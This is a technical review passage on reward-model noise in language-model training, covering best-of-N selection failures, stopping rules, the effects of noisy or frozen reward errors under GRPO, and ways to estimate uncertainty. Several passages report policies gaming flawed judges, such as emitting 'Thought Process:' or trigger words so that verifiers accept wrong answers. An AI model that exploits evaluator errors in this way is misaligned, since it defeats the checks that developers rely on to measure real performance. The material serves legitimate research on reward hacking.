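*Whether or Where?* measured how often selection backfires in PPE, a public dataset with 32 responses to each prompt from four language models. It tested 13 reward models on five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general exam questions, following precise instructions, and writing Python programs (a test set called MBPP+). For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, it compared the share of correct responses among the four highest-scoring of the 32 with the share among all 32. If the share is lower among the top four, selecting them is worse than drawing responses at random.

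Six of the 65 differences were negative, and all six were in code generation.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Top four minus average, in points | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
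| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |

Uneven noise is only part of the explanation. Four of these models rank pairs less accurately than a coin toss. Symmetric errors that average zero can't push accuracy below chance, so these models must be somewhat biased toward incorrect programs. Their best N is 1, which means not using the reward model. Eurus fits uneven noise better because its accuracy rises slightly and then falls. It is the only one of the 65 combinations whose rise and fall passed the study's statistical test.

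The failures also depend on which language model wrote the programs. When the reward model Eurus scored them, Llama 3 8B's top-scoring programs were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than its average, but Claude 3 Haiku's were correct 12.7 points less often than its own average. The other five reward models also helped with some language models and hurt with others. A number of candidates that is safe for one language model may therefore be unsafe for another, even on the same task.

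The incorrect programs that reached the top looked polished. They were typically about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to have valid syntax and a description of the main function, but less likely to contain examples or tests. These correlations don't show which features raised the scores.

Failures among the highest-scoring responses were rare overall, but a set of 32 responses is too small to reveal a defect in the top 1% of scores. The reward models and policies also date from 2024 or earlier. In a deeper search, four reward models scored 256 answers to each of 1,819 mathematics problems. None showed a clear decline when given the problem and answer in the normal format.

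One of them, Tulu-3 8B, did fail on the harder of the two problem sets when it received the answer without the question. Accuracy peaked at 4 candidates instead of 64 and had fallen 6.0 points by 256. The missing question was not the only cause, because accuracy showed no clear decline when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual conversation format. The unusual format, which presented the answer as if a user had written it, probably contributed.

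### Deciding when to stop

The simplest remedy is a cap on N. *Whether or Where?* tested one by splitting each task's prompts into two halves. If the top four responses were worse than average on one half, it chose the N that worked best there and applied it to the other half. Otherwise, it left N at 32. It then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

Capping raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points on the six with negative differences. A softer rule, which chooses at random among all 32 candidates but gives higher-ranked ones a better chance, did about as well, gaining 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the six.

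Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the check on the top of the ranking did. Capping gave a clear gain in nine of the 130 half-splits, eight of them in code generation. When one of these nine was compared with a randomly chosen half-split from the rest, the check rated the one with the clear gain as riskier 98.3% of the time. Using low ranking accuracy as the measure of risk gave the correct order 97.2% of the time, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In these data, most models that failed at the top of the ranking were also poor on the rest of it.

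That need not hold elsewhere, as the simulated evaluator with 83% accuracy shows. Unlike ranking accuracy, the check on top-ranked responses also helps a developer estimate how many candidates to draw. Both measures require responses with known correctness.

Khalaf and colleagues use such labels to find the peak directly. Their method, HedgeTune, estimates how true reward changes with the score's quantile and solves for the N at which the slope of V is zero. In one test, they reversed the relation between score and true reward for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to one prompt, to make the top of the ranking misleading. With around 50 or more candidates, a tuned version of the softer rule gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, with a quarter of the labels corrupted in some runs. Some of these models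 were useful up to a point, and HedgeTune found a good place to stop. Others gave scores that conflicted with the larger model's throughout, and for these it was best to skip selection.

Labels are often unavailable when a system is answering users. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a rule that uses only the scores. As candidates arrive, the rule fits two normal curves to their scores and treats the curve with the higher average as the correct responses. Once there are at least 32 candidates, it stops sampling if the curve with the lower average is wider and the number of candidates has passed the estimated N*. In tests with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model with which accuracy often rose and then fell, the rule beat plain best-of-N on the problem sets where accuracy declined, and it drew far fewer samples. It did not raise accuracy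 where more search kept helping. The rule would mislead a developer whose reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average, as several of the models in the code tests seem to do.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how strongly selection favours high scores and leaves N unchanged. For each prompt, the method measures how the top scores are distributed below the maximum possible score. If few responses score near the maximum, it behaves much like best-of-N and strongly favours the highest scorers. If many crowd near the maximum, it switches to a pessimistic rule, under which a response's chance of selection grows only in proportion to its score. Hsu and colleagues call this crowding a heavy tail, but the term describes the scores and is unrelated to heavy-tailed errors.

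In tests with up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, plain best-of-N often became less accurate as N grew. The purely pessimistic rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive method also avoided the decline and reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic rule. The adaptive method works less reliably with fewer than 50 candidates, which are too few for a steady estimate of the tail.

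The distribution of scores can't by itself show whether the top scorers are good. Many scores near the maximum might mean that the question is easy and most answers are right, or that the evaluator overrates a common mistake. In the 65 combinations, the spread of the top scores predicted failures worse than guessing. It assigned the higher risk to the right case only 35.5% of the time. This did not directly test Best-of-Tails, which needs scores with a known maximum, because the public data lacked such scores.

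## What does uneven noise do during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can push a policy toward responses with noisy scores even if those scores are right on average. How strongly it does so depends on whether the evaluator makes the same error every time it scores a given response or a different error each time, and on how easily the policy can produce the overrated responses.

### A bonus for noisy regions

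The KL-penalised training objective, with penalty strength β and reference policy π₀, has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(s(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerators over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, one extra point of score multiplies a response's weight by e², or about 7.4.

Suppose the errors in a region are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each error e multiplies its response's weight by exp(e/β), and positive and negative errors do not cancel. With β = 0.5, an error of +1 multiplies the weight by 7.4 and an error of −1 multiplies it by 0.14, which averages 3.8 instead of 1. Over the whole normal distribution the average is

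average of exp(e/β) = exp(σ² / 2β²)

The region's expected weight, before division by Z(x), is therefore

expected weight = Σ π₀(y|x) · exp([r(x, y) + σ²/2β] / β)

An error-free evaluator that added σ²/2β to the score of every response in the region would give the region the same weight. The table compares two regions with β = 0.5.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of errors (σ) | 0.25 | 1 |
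| Average error in the responses the trained policy writes (σ²/β) | 0.125 | 2 |
| KL penalty for concentrating on overrated responses | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Net bonus (σ²/2β) | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Effect on the region's weight | × 1.13 | × 7.39 |

If the two regions are equally good and equally likely at the start, B ends up with about 6.5 times the weight of A, or 87% of the policy's output. This shift lowers the true reward only when B is worse than A, but the policy still favours B unless its responses are worth at least 0.94 points less than A's. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.25 raises the ratio from 6.5 to about 1,800.

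These figures are expected weights, and the actual weights will be close to them only if each region has many responses with independent errors and no single response takes a large share of the total. In region B, with β = 0.5, the actual weight of 5,400 equally likely responses would typically be within about 10% of the expected value, but with 54 responses it could easily be half or double. With β = 0.25, even nine million responses would leave as much uncertainty as 54 do with β = 0.5. When a region has too few responses, a handful of badly overrated ones take most of the weight, and the formula overstates the weight a noisy region typically gets. A language model can write far more than nine million answers to a question, but paraphrases of the same answer probably share an error, so there are many fewer independent errors than answers. Developers also usually stop training before the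 policy reaches the optimum.

### Fresh noise and frozen error

The bonus exists only if the evaluator makes the same error each time it scores a given response. If it makes a new random error each time, a response's average score is its true reward, and the policy gains nothing by moving to the noisy region.

*On Training in Imagination* proves a version of this for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. REINFORCE samples K responses and adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction

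(1/K) Σ (r + η) · ∇log π(y|x)

Here η is the noise in one score, and ∇log π(y|x) is the change in parameters that most increases the probability of response y. If η averages zero and is independent of the response, its contribution to the update averages zero, but it makes each update vary more. When each response gets a single reward, the noise adds at most σ²W²/K to the variance of the update, where W² is the average squared length of ∇log π. A developer can therefore offset a fourfold increase in noise variance by using four times as many responses.

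Under the same bound, grading k times as many responses once each limits the noise as much as averaging k judge calls on each response. Both use the same number of judge calls, but grading more responses also reduces the ordinary randomness of sampling them.

Neither option removes a frozen error, so training still moves the policy toward responses that the evaluator always overrates.

### One misjudged answer among four

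Most recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. In the form that *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) sets out, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (sᵢ − average score in the group) / (standard deviation of scores in the group)

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose four answers score 6, 7, 8 and 15, but the last should have scored 6.

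| True reward | Score | Advantage from the scores | Advantage from the true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | −0.85 | −0.90 |
| 7 | 7 | −0.57 | +0.30 |
| 8 | 8 | −0.28 | +1.51 |
| 6 | 15 | +1.70 | −0.90 |

The misjudged answer raises the group average to 9, which is more than any of the other three scored. Training now reinforces that answer, which is one of the two worst, and discourages the best one.

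Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of a single error. In a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four responses, so a score of 150 would have hardly more effect than a score of 15. The limit rises with group size, reaching 3.87 for 16 responses.

If the error were drawn afresh each time, with +9 and −9 equally likely, the last answer would score −3 half the time. In those cases, the advantages would be +0.34, +0.57, +0.80 and −1.71. Averaged over both errors, they are −0.25, 0.00, +0.26 and −0.01. Training still favours the best answer, but with about a sixth of the correct strength, and it hardly discourages the last answer. The result for REINFORCE only partly holds for GRPO, because the noise also changes the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. A frozen error of +9 is worse, because the same bad answer gets an advantage of about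 +1.70 every time it appears in a group like this one.

### Noise on some prompts

When the noise depends only on the prompt, no response gains a bonus over another response to the same prompt. If all the responses share the same error, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average. If the errors are independent but have the same spread for every response, each response gets the same expected bonus, and dividing by Z(x) cancels it.

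Even so, noise on one prompt can affect the answers to others, because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them. In the earlier example of the English and Swahili questions, true quality has a variance of 1 and the errors have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. GRPO gives both questions advantages of the same typical size, but true quality accounts for 80% of their variance on the English question and only 20% on the Swahili one. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Advantages would typically be twice as large on the Swahili question as on the English one, so the less reliable scores would have more influence on the shared parameters.

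The division causes a problem when the responses to a prompt are almost equally good. Scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 10, even if the difference of 0.1 is an error. A similar problem arises on questions that are too hard for the policy. If all eight responses are wrong, a correct pass/fail verifier gives them equal rewards and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of them, that response gets an advantage of +2.65.

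Frozen errors on some prompts could also change the policy's behavior on others. A policy that earns undeserved reward for long Swahili answers may start writing longer English ones. The experiments that Gupta and Joshi review include one clear case of damage outside the training task. After training on mathematics with noisy rewards, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 43.9% on a set of science questions instead of 73.9%. The noise in that experiment was not confined to certain prompts, so the result does not show how much noisy Swahili scores would harm English answers.

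### Accurate scores that teach slowly

An evaluator can also rank every response correctly and still be a poor source of reward. If it scores a policy's likely responses 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02, a training method that doesn't rescale the scores gets almost no signal from them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

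(average variance of scores among responses to the same prompt)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in this variance therefore raises the minimum training time tenfold. The bound applies to any reward, including the true one, no matter how accurate its rankings are.

The study tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a stronger reward model's scores serving as the true reward. One evaluator kept all the true rankings but reduced the gaps between scores, giving it a score variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate evaluator raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

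Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with score variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the experiment's design, since the most accurate of the six was built to have low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the ordinary reward models and could start to fall.

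A wide spread of scores helps only if it reflects quality, and noise also widens the spread. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest score variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. Because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise to match. If all the gaps between scores shrank by the same factor, GRPO would restore them by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but this would magnify any errors in the scores by the same factor.

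### How much random error training tolerates

Most experiments on noisy rewards use mathematics or code, where researchers can check the true reward, and add errors to a pass/fail verifier at a known rate. None of the experiments described here lets the policy choose between precisely and erratically scored regions that both have zero average error, so they do not test the variance bonus directly. They do show how training responds to fresh and frozen errors.

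Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain why random errors can be fairly harmless. Let J be the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect ones that it accepts. In GRPO,

average advantage of correct responses − average advantage of incorrect responses = J / (standard deviation of rewards)

Correct responses become more likely as long as J is positive. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors slow learning but don't change the final result, unless J is zero or negative. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs, accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

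Real verifiers can have a J well above zero. Gupta and Joshi report figures from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) for a mathematics reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted 2.0% of incorrect ones, which gives a J of 0.59. As with accuracy, though, a good overall figure can hide a region where J is negative. If J is 0.8 on algebra and −0.2 on geometry, the average over equal numbers of questions is 0.3, but by this theory the policy would still get worse at geometry.

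J also doesn't measure which kind of error is more common. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues at J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors. The formula suggests one reason for the difference. Suppose 10% of responses are correct. A verifier that accepts 30% of the correct responses and none of the others produces an advantage gap of 1.76. One that accepts all the correct responses and 70% of the others has the same J, but its rewards vary more, so the gap is 0.68.

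The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can tolerate noisy rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics and reversed the rewards for every response to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from about 5% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. At 50%, training failed. Llama 3.1 8B tolerated much less noise, and according to Gupta and Joshi, its training collapsed at 30%.

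Most of the Qwen model's gain didn't require correct rewards. When Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded only phrases such as "First I need to", accuracy still reached 70.2% before declining. The 72.0% result is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned much from the correct rewards.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied which results they reversed. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, rewarded it for the share of unit tests its programs passed, and drew new errors each time a problem came up. The table gives scores on 90 other problems, graded with correct tests. The model scored 48.7 before this training.

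| Errors during training | Best score | Final score | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 88.4 | 4 |
| 10% of groups, all results reversed | 89.1 | 88.3 | 6 |
| 10% of responses, all results reversed | 86.4 | 86.3 | 2 |
| 10% of individual test results reversed | 85.4 | 85.2 | 2 |

Reversing the rewards for a whole group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens to a share p of groups, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign for any p below 50%. Reversing the rewards for single responses changes how responses rank within the group and does more damage. Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that errors on single responses would only slow training.

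When whole groups were reversed, the average late score stayed within one point of the clean runs up to a 20% error rate and within about two points at 30%, then dropped sharply at 40%. These measurements are imprecise, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Errors on single responses can lower scores much more in other settings. Gupta and Joshi report that *Noise-corrected GRPO* found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. Some of that loss probably came from leaving out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update.

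Another problem with results on MATH-500 is that some Qwen models may have seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations. The model improved reliably with correct rewards but little or not at all with random or incorrect ones. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination is only part of the explanation, because models also tolerated bad rewards on some logic tasks they could already do well, though such rewards consistently failed to help on tasks they did badly.

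### Errors that stay the same

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that real verifiers don't reverse rewards at random. A verifier with a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. They tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced. An earlier study found little harm with the same data, but 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers were correct or not clearly wrong. After removing those answers, Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew, with a loss of 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%.

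The policy received more reward from the wrong answers than it did from correct ones in a separate run, because it was already likely to produce the wrong ones. An error in the data for one question thus rewarded a particular response that the policy could easily produce. None of five methods for stabilising GRPO, including one that used the true error rate, recovered the loss.

Zhu and Kang found similar losses from human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372. Across five models, policies trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than policies trained on the corrected ones.

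Frozen errors do not always do this much harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies wrong programs that a benchmark's own unit tests accept every time. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with such tests in which the tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but accuracy on new problems barely changed. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit the tests.

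Learned evaluators give mixed results. Lv and colleagues trained policies on open-ended questions with reward models of 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy. In head-to-head comparisons on 200 questions, the policy trained with the 85% model narrowly beat the one trained with the 75% model, by a net 4%, and clearly beat the one trained with the 65% model. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with judges that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Each judge had only one training run, and the two differed in both accuracy and error pattern.

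Training fails most completely when the policy can easily produce what the evaluator overrates. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the loss in accuracy depended on how often the policy initially produced the overrated feature, multiplied by the advantage the feature earned. A verifier that always accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. One that accepted answers beginning with "Certainly" left accuracy stuck at 64.3%. When the verifier wrongly accepted answers with a feature only half the time, the policy did not exploit the feature, because the advantage was too small. Neither J nor the overall error rate could predict these outcomes, because neither measures whether the policy can learn to cause an error.

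Automated judges have caused similar collapses without any planted errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to answer "Thought Process:" 94% of the time because its judge accepted that as correct. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. All ten runs used the same judge, so chance differences in what each policy tried probably helped determine which ones found the wrong answers it accepted.

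## Can a reward model tell where it is unreliable?

A reward model can partly identify where it is unreliable. It can estimate how much of its training data resembled a given response, and if it was trained on several people's judgments, it can learn which responses people disagree about. But it cannot detect a mistake that every training run learned from the same data.

### Where uneven noise comes from

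Having too few training examples of one kind of input produces epistemic uncertainty, which more examples would reduce. If a reward model is trained on few comparisons of Swahili answers, many different scoring rules fit the data equally well, and chance largely determines which one it learns.

A policy can create such a shortage during training by moving away from the responses that the reward model learned from. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five copies of T5, a Google language model, from different random seeds and fine-tuning each copy five times on the same data. The 25 resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data of the same kind, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But as a policy trained against one of them, the models increasingly disagreed on how to rank its summaries,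 especially when the KL penalty was weak. Labeling the policy's current responses would help, but only until the policy moves again.

Disagreement between people produces aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels would measure more precisely but not remove. Such disagreement is common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and labeled their causes, often more than one per pair. The amount of detail contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%.

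Some questions are beyond the annotator's competence. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give each annotator a reliability c that scales the true difference in reward:

P(annotator prefers y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

If y₁ is better by two points, an annotator with c = 1 chooses it 88% of the time, and one with c = 0.1 chooses it only 55% of the time. Distinguishing that 55% from guessing with reasonable confidence would take about 400 labels from annotators with c = 0.1. At c = 0 no number of labels helps, and below zero more labels make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. The remedy is a more competent annotator. The same applies when an automated judge supplies the labels.

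The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what the reward model receives as input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from that input. One of their datasets mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. A model that isn't given the instruction for each pair can't resolve the resulting conflicts, however much data it has. Adding the instruction to its input would remove many of them.

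### Uneven disagreement turns into bias

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model with unlimited data ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

Borda count of y = average probability that a person prefers y to another response

The reward model's ranking by Borda count can differ from the ranking by average value. In the paper's simulation, the options are numbers a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth a to everyone. Options from 0.8 up are worth 2a to half of the people and nothing to the other half, so their average value is still a. The option at 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.5, because half of the people rank it near the top and the other half near the bottom. The option at 0.4 also has a Borda count of 0.5, so the reward model would give both the same score, although the option at 0.9 is worth more than twice as much on average.

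This error occurs because the disagreement is uneven. If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value under mild conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons of two options. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that preferences among three responses are needed when annotators differ in ways the data does not record.

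### Ways to estimate the uncertainty

An ordinary reward model returns one number per response, so a divided vote appears only as a small gap between two scores, and two equally good responses produce the same small gap. The methods below add a measure of uncertainty. K is the number of ensemble members or repetitions.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Uncertainty captured | Extra cost |
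|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of whole models | Comparisons, K random seeds | Mean and spread of K scores | Epistemic | K times the training and scoring |
| Ensemble of small heads | Comparisons, one frozen network | Mean and spread of K scores | Epistemic, in the final layers only | Small |
| Bayesian last layer | Comparisons, features from a frozen network | Score and standard deviation | Epistemic, in the final layer only | One matrix calculation per response |
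| Mean-and-variance head | Comparisons, ideally from several people | Score and variance | Aleatoric | One more output |
| Quantile regression | Numerical ratings | Several points of the rating distribution | Aleatoric | One output per point |
| Stated confidence | A request in the judge's instructions | A percentage | An unknown mixture | A few words of output |
| Repeated sampling | K calls to a judge | Share of calls for each verdict | The judge's own randomness | K times the calls |

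**Ensembles.** An ensemble's uncertainty is the standard deviation of its members' scores. With few members this is a rough estimate. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical relative error of the variance estimated from K members as √(2 / (K − 1)), which is 71% for five members and still 32% for 20.

The ensemble members also need a common zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves arbitrary. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Without this penalty, part of the spread in the members' scores would come from different zero points rather than uncertainty.

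**Bayesian last layers.** A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, z, called an embedding. A Bayesian last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of these numbers and keeps track of how well the training data determined each weight. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected response in each training pair, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. H adds up how much the training pairs differed in each direction. If 10,000 pairs differed by one unit in some feature and in nothing else, a response with one unit of that feature gets an uncertainty of about 0.01, compared with about 0.5 if there were only four such pairs. The method measures the shortage of examples directly, but it relies on the frozen network's embeddings,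 so the uncertainty will be too low if the network gives an unfamiliar kind of response a familiar embedding.

Scoring takes one pass through the network, plus a calculation that grows with the square of the embedding's length. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, that calculation takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than the pass itself.

**Means and variances.** A mean-and-variance head predicts a score μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The predicted preference is

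P(y₁ beats y₂) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A divisive response gets a large σ, which pulls the prediction toward 50% without changing its score. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the predicted variances to measure how much hidden context a dataset contains:

r² = variance of μ across responses / (variance of μ across responses + average σ²)

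The r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons, and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined value shows that the head detected the conflict without information about which instruction applied. These variances do not show where the training data was sparse.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify pairs of responses that divide people. They measured how often a model rates a divisive pair as more doubtful than a pair on which people agreed. Guessing would score 50%. Ordinary reward models scored 40–49% when a small gap between the two responses' scores was treated as a sign of doubt. Models with mean-and-variance heads, trained on every annotator's label, reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and they picked the preferred response about as accurately as ordinary models. A model that predicted the full distribution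 of 1-to-5 ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These last two kinds of model did better than guessing, but a developer who used them to find divisive pairs would still miss many.

The variances have no fixed scale, because doubling every μ and σ leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two quality thresholds fix the scale. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 16% chance of exceeding 2, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

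In the experiments, a stronger reward model or an automated judge supplied the threshold labels. Adding these labels raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on which evaluator supplied them. The plain mean-and-variance model was trained without them, so some of the gain probably comes from the extra information about quality. In each experiment the labels came from a single evaluator, so they fix the scale of the variances but add no evidence about how much people disagree.

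Quantile regression predicts points such as the rating that 10% of people would fall below. To learn this 10% point, training penalizes an estimate that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Predicted 10%, 50% and 90% points of 2, 7 and 8 would mean that most people like the response and a few strongly dislike it, a skew that a variance can't show. Hahami and colleagues describe a reward model by Dorka (2024) that uses quantile regression to learn a full distribution, which can have several peaks.

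Asking an automated judge for its confidence takes almost no extra work, but the number may reflect missing knowledge, human disagreement or a habit of phrasing. Developers can't tell in advance which it reflects, so they have to check it against known outcomes. Hahami and colleagues suggest training reward models on these confidence numbers, because a label that records only the winner is the same for a 51% preference as for a 99% preference.

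Sampling a judge's verdict repeatedly gives an estimate of its confidence without asking the judge to state one. Eisenstein and colleagues had a PaLM 2 judge compare each pair of responses 16 times, eight in each order, and took the majority verdict. The share of calls that favored the winner could also serve as a confidence estimate, with a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points at 16 calls. This estimate doesn't account for errors that all the calls share, such as a preference for one position when every call uses the same order.

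Judges also tend to pick a winner rather than call a tie when people disagree about which response is better. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a judge named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed, compared with 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed about the winner. It named a winner in only 42.6% of the pairs that people agreed were ties.

### A comparison of four methods

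*RewardUQ* compares estimators of epistemic uncertainty on equal terms. It leaves out mean-and-variance heads because it assumes that the reward itself is fixed and that all the randomness lies in people's choices between responses. The four methods are:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen network
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify every layer
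- dropout, which switches off random parts of a fine-tuned model's last internal layer 20 times and compares the resulting scores
- a Bayesian last layer

Each method returns a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. The multiplier β is 2 for the small heads and dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Suppose the scores are 3 and 1 and β is 2. With u = 0.4 for both, the intervals run from 2.2 to 3.8 and from 0.2 to 1.8, so the prediction is confident. With u = 0.6 for both, the intervals overlap.

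The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs that the model ranks both confidently and correctly. The confident-false rate is the share that it ranks confidently but wrongly. A ranking score combines them, with w for overall accuracy:

ranking score = confident-true rate / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − confident-false rate / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

The two measures of calibration are the expected calibration error of the predicted preferences and the bound error, which counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the limits that the intervals imply. In the example with u = 0.4, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the chance that people prefer the first response lies between 60% and 97%. Very wide intervals can easily have a low bound error, so the confident-true rate matters too.

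*RewardUQ* tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons, also trained it on two other datasets, and tested all the resulting models on RewardBench. The starting networks were plain Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with up to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The adapters and dropout required too much compute to test above 4 billion parameters.

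The Bayesian layer had the best ranking score in most settings but fell behind the small heads on UltraFeedback. The network's size and starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from Skywork raised accuracy and the confident-true rate, and helped most with the small heads and the Bayesian layer, which keep the network frozen. With plain Qwen3 as the starting model, the adapters and dropout did better because they could adjust the network. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so *RewardUQ* concludes that a different starting model could have improved their estimates.

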